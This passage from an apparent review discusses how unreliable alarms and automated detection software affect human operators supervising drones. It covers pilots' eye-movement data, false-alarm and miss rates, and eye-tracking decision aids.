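Pilots whose alarm stayed silent for some failures looked promptly when it sounded, but they no longer trusted its silence and spent more time checking the gauges than pilots with no alarm. This left less time for the camera picture, and they seem to have missed more bunkers, although the differences in bunker detection were only marginally significant. Despite the extra checking in routine flight, they missed 42 percent of failures when they were busy.

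The eye-movement data still don't establish why pilots missed failures. The shares of looking time come from routine flight, when pilots missed no failures, and the researchers didn't report whether pilots looked at the gauges during the failures they missed. The 19-second figure for pilots without an alarm is also odd, since they responded after 11.5 seconds on average and could hardly have responded before looking. Perhaps it includes failures they never reported.

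The experiment varied reliability and workload but not the number of aircraft, so it can't show whether an unreliable alarm does more harm when a second aircraft is added. Two later studies tested unreliable automation with larger teams of vehicles, but neither examined the effect of adding vehicles. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences on Supervisory Control* describes an experiment with four ground robots, in which RoboLeader's advice was 60 or 90 percent reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, tested how reliability and time on task affected 131 people who operated several drones.

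### Software that searches the pictures first

In 2003, the pilots had to find the bunkers themselves. In newer systems, software searches the camera images and a person checks what it reports. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue system in which one operator supervises a fleet of drones and has to approve each suspected target. The designers set two confidence thresholds to balance false alarms against missed detections, and the same balance determined how the pilots treated their gauge alarm.

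*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports what such an operator would receive. The system plans routes for up to five drones from a one-sentence request, so giving the order takes no more work with five drones than with one. But a typical mission produced 37 pictures for the operator to inspect. In the median oil-spill mission, 95 percent of the pictures showed the spill, while in the median wildfire mission 57 percent showed the fire. By comparison, 75 percent of the alarms were genuine in the group of pilots who learned to distrust theirs. A picture is easier to check than an alarm because it contains the evidence, so operators may tolerate more false reports. Nobody supervised these missions, so the results can't show how many real incidents a person would overlook among the false ones.

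In six missions, a drone flew over the incident but the software didn't report it. An operator who sees only the reported pictures can't catch such an incident. Adding drones then creates misses unrelated to the operator's attention, and a count of what the operator overlooked would leave them out.

Tests with people often measure something other than misses. Xu and colleagues paused their simulation to ask pilots questions such as why particular drones had stopped. A pilot who couldn't answer had lost track of a drone but might still have noticed the problem in time if the simulation had kept running, and one who could answer might still have responded too late. Awareness fell in that study as the number of drones rose from 5 to 10, which makes more misses likely, but we can't tell from this how many.

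Eye trackers are becoming part of the operator's equipment as well as the experimenter's. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) assessed an eye-tracking decision aid for a simulated drone system. A system that tracks the operator's gaze could separate alerts the operator never looked at from those the operator looked at but didn't answer. Moving or brightening an alert might help with the first kind but would do little for the second.
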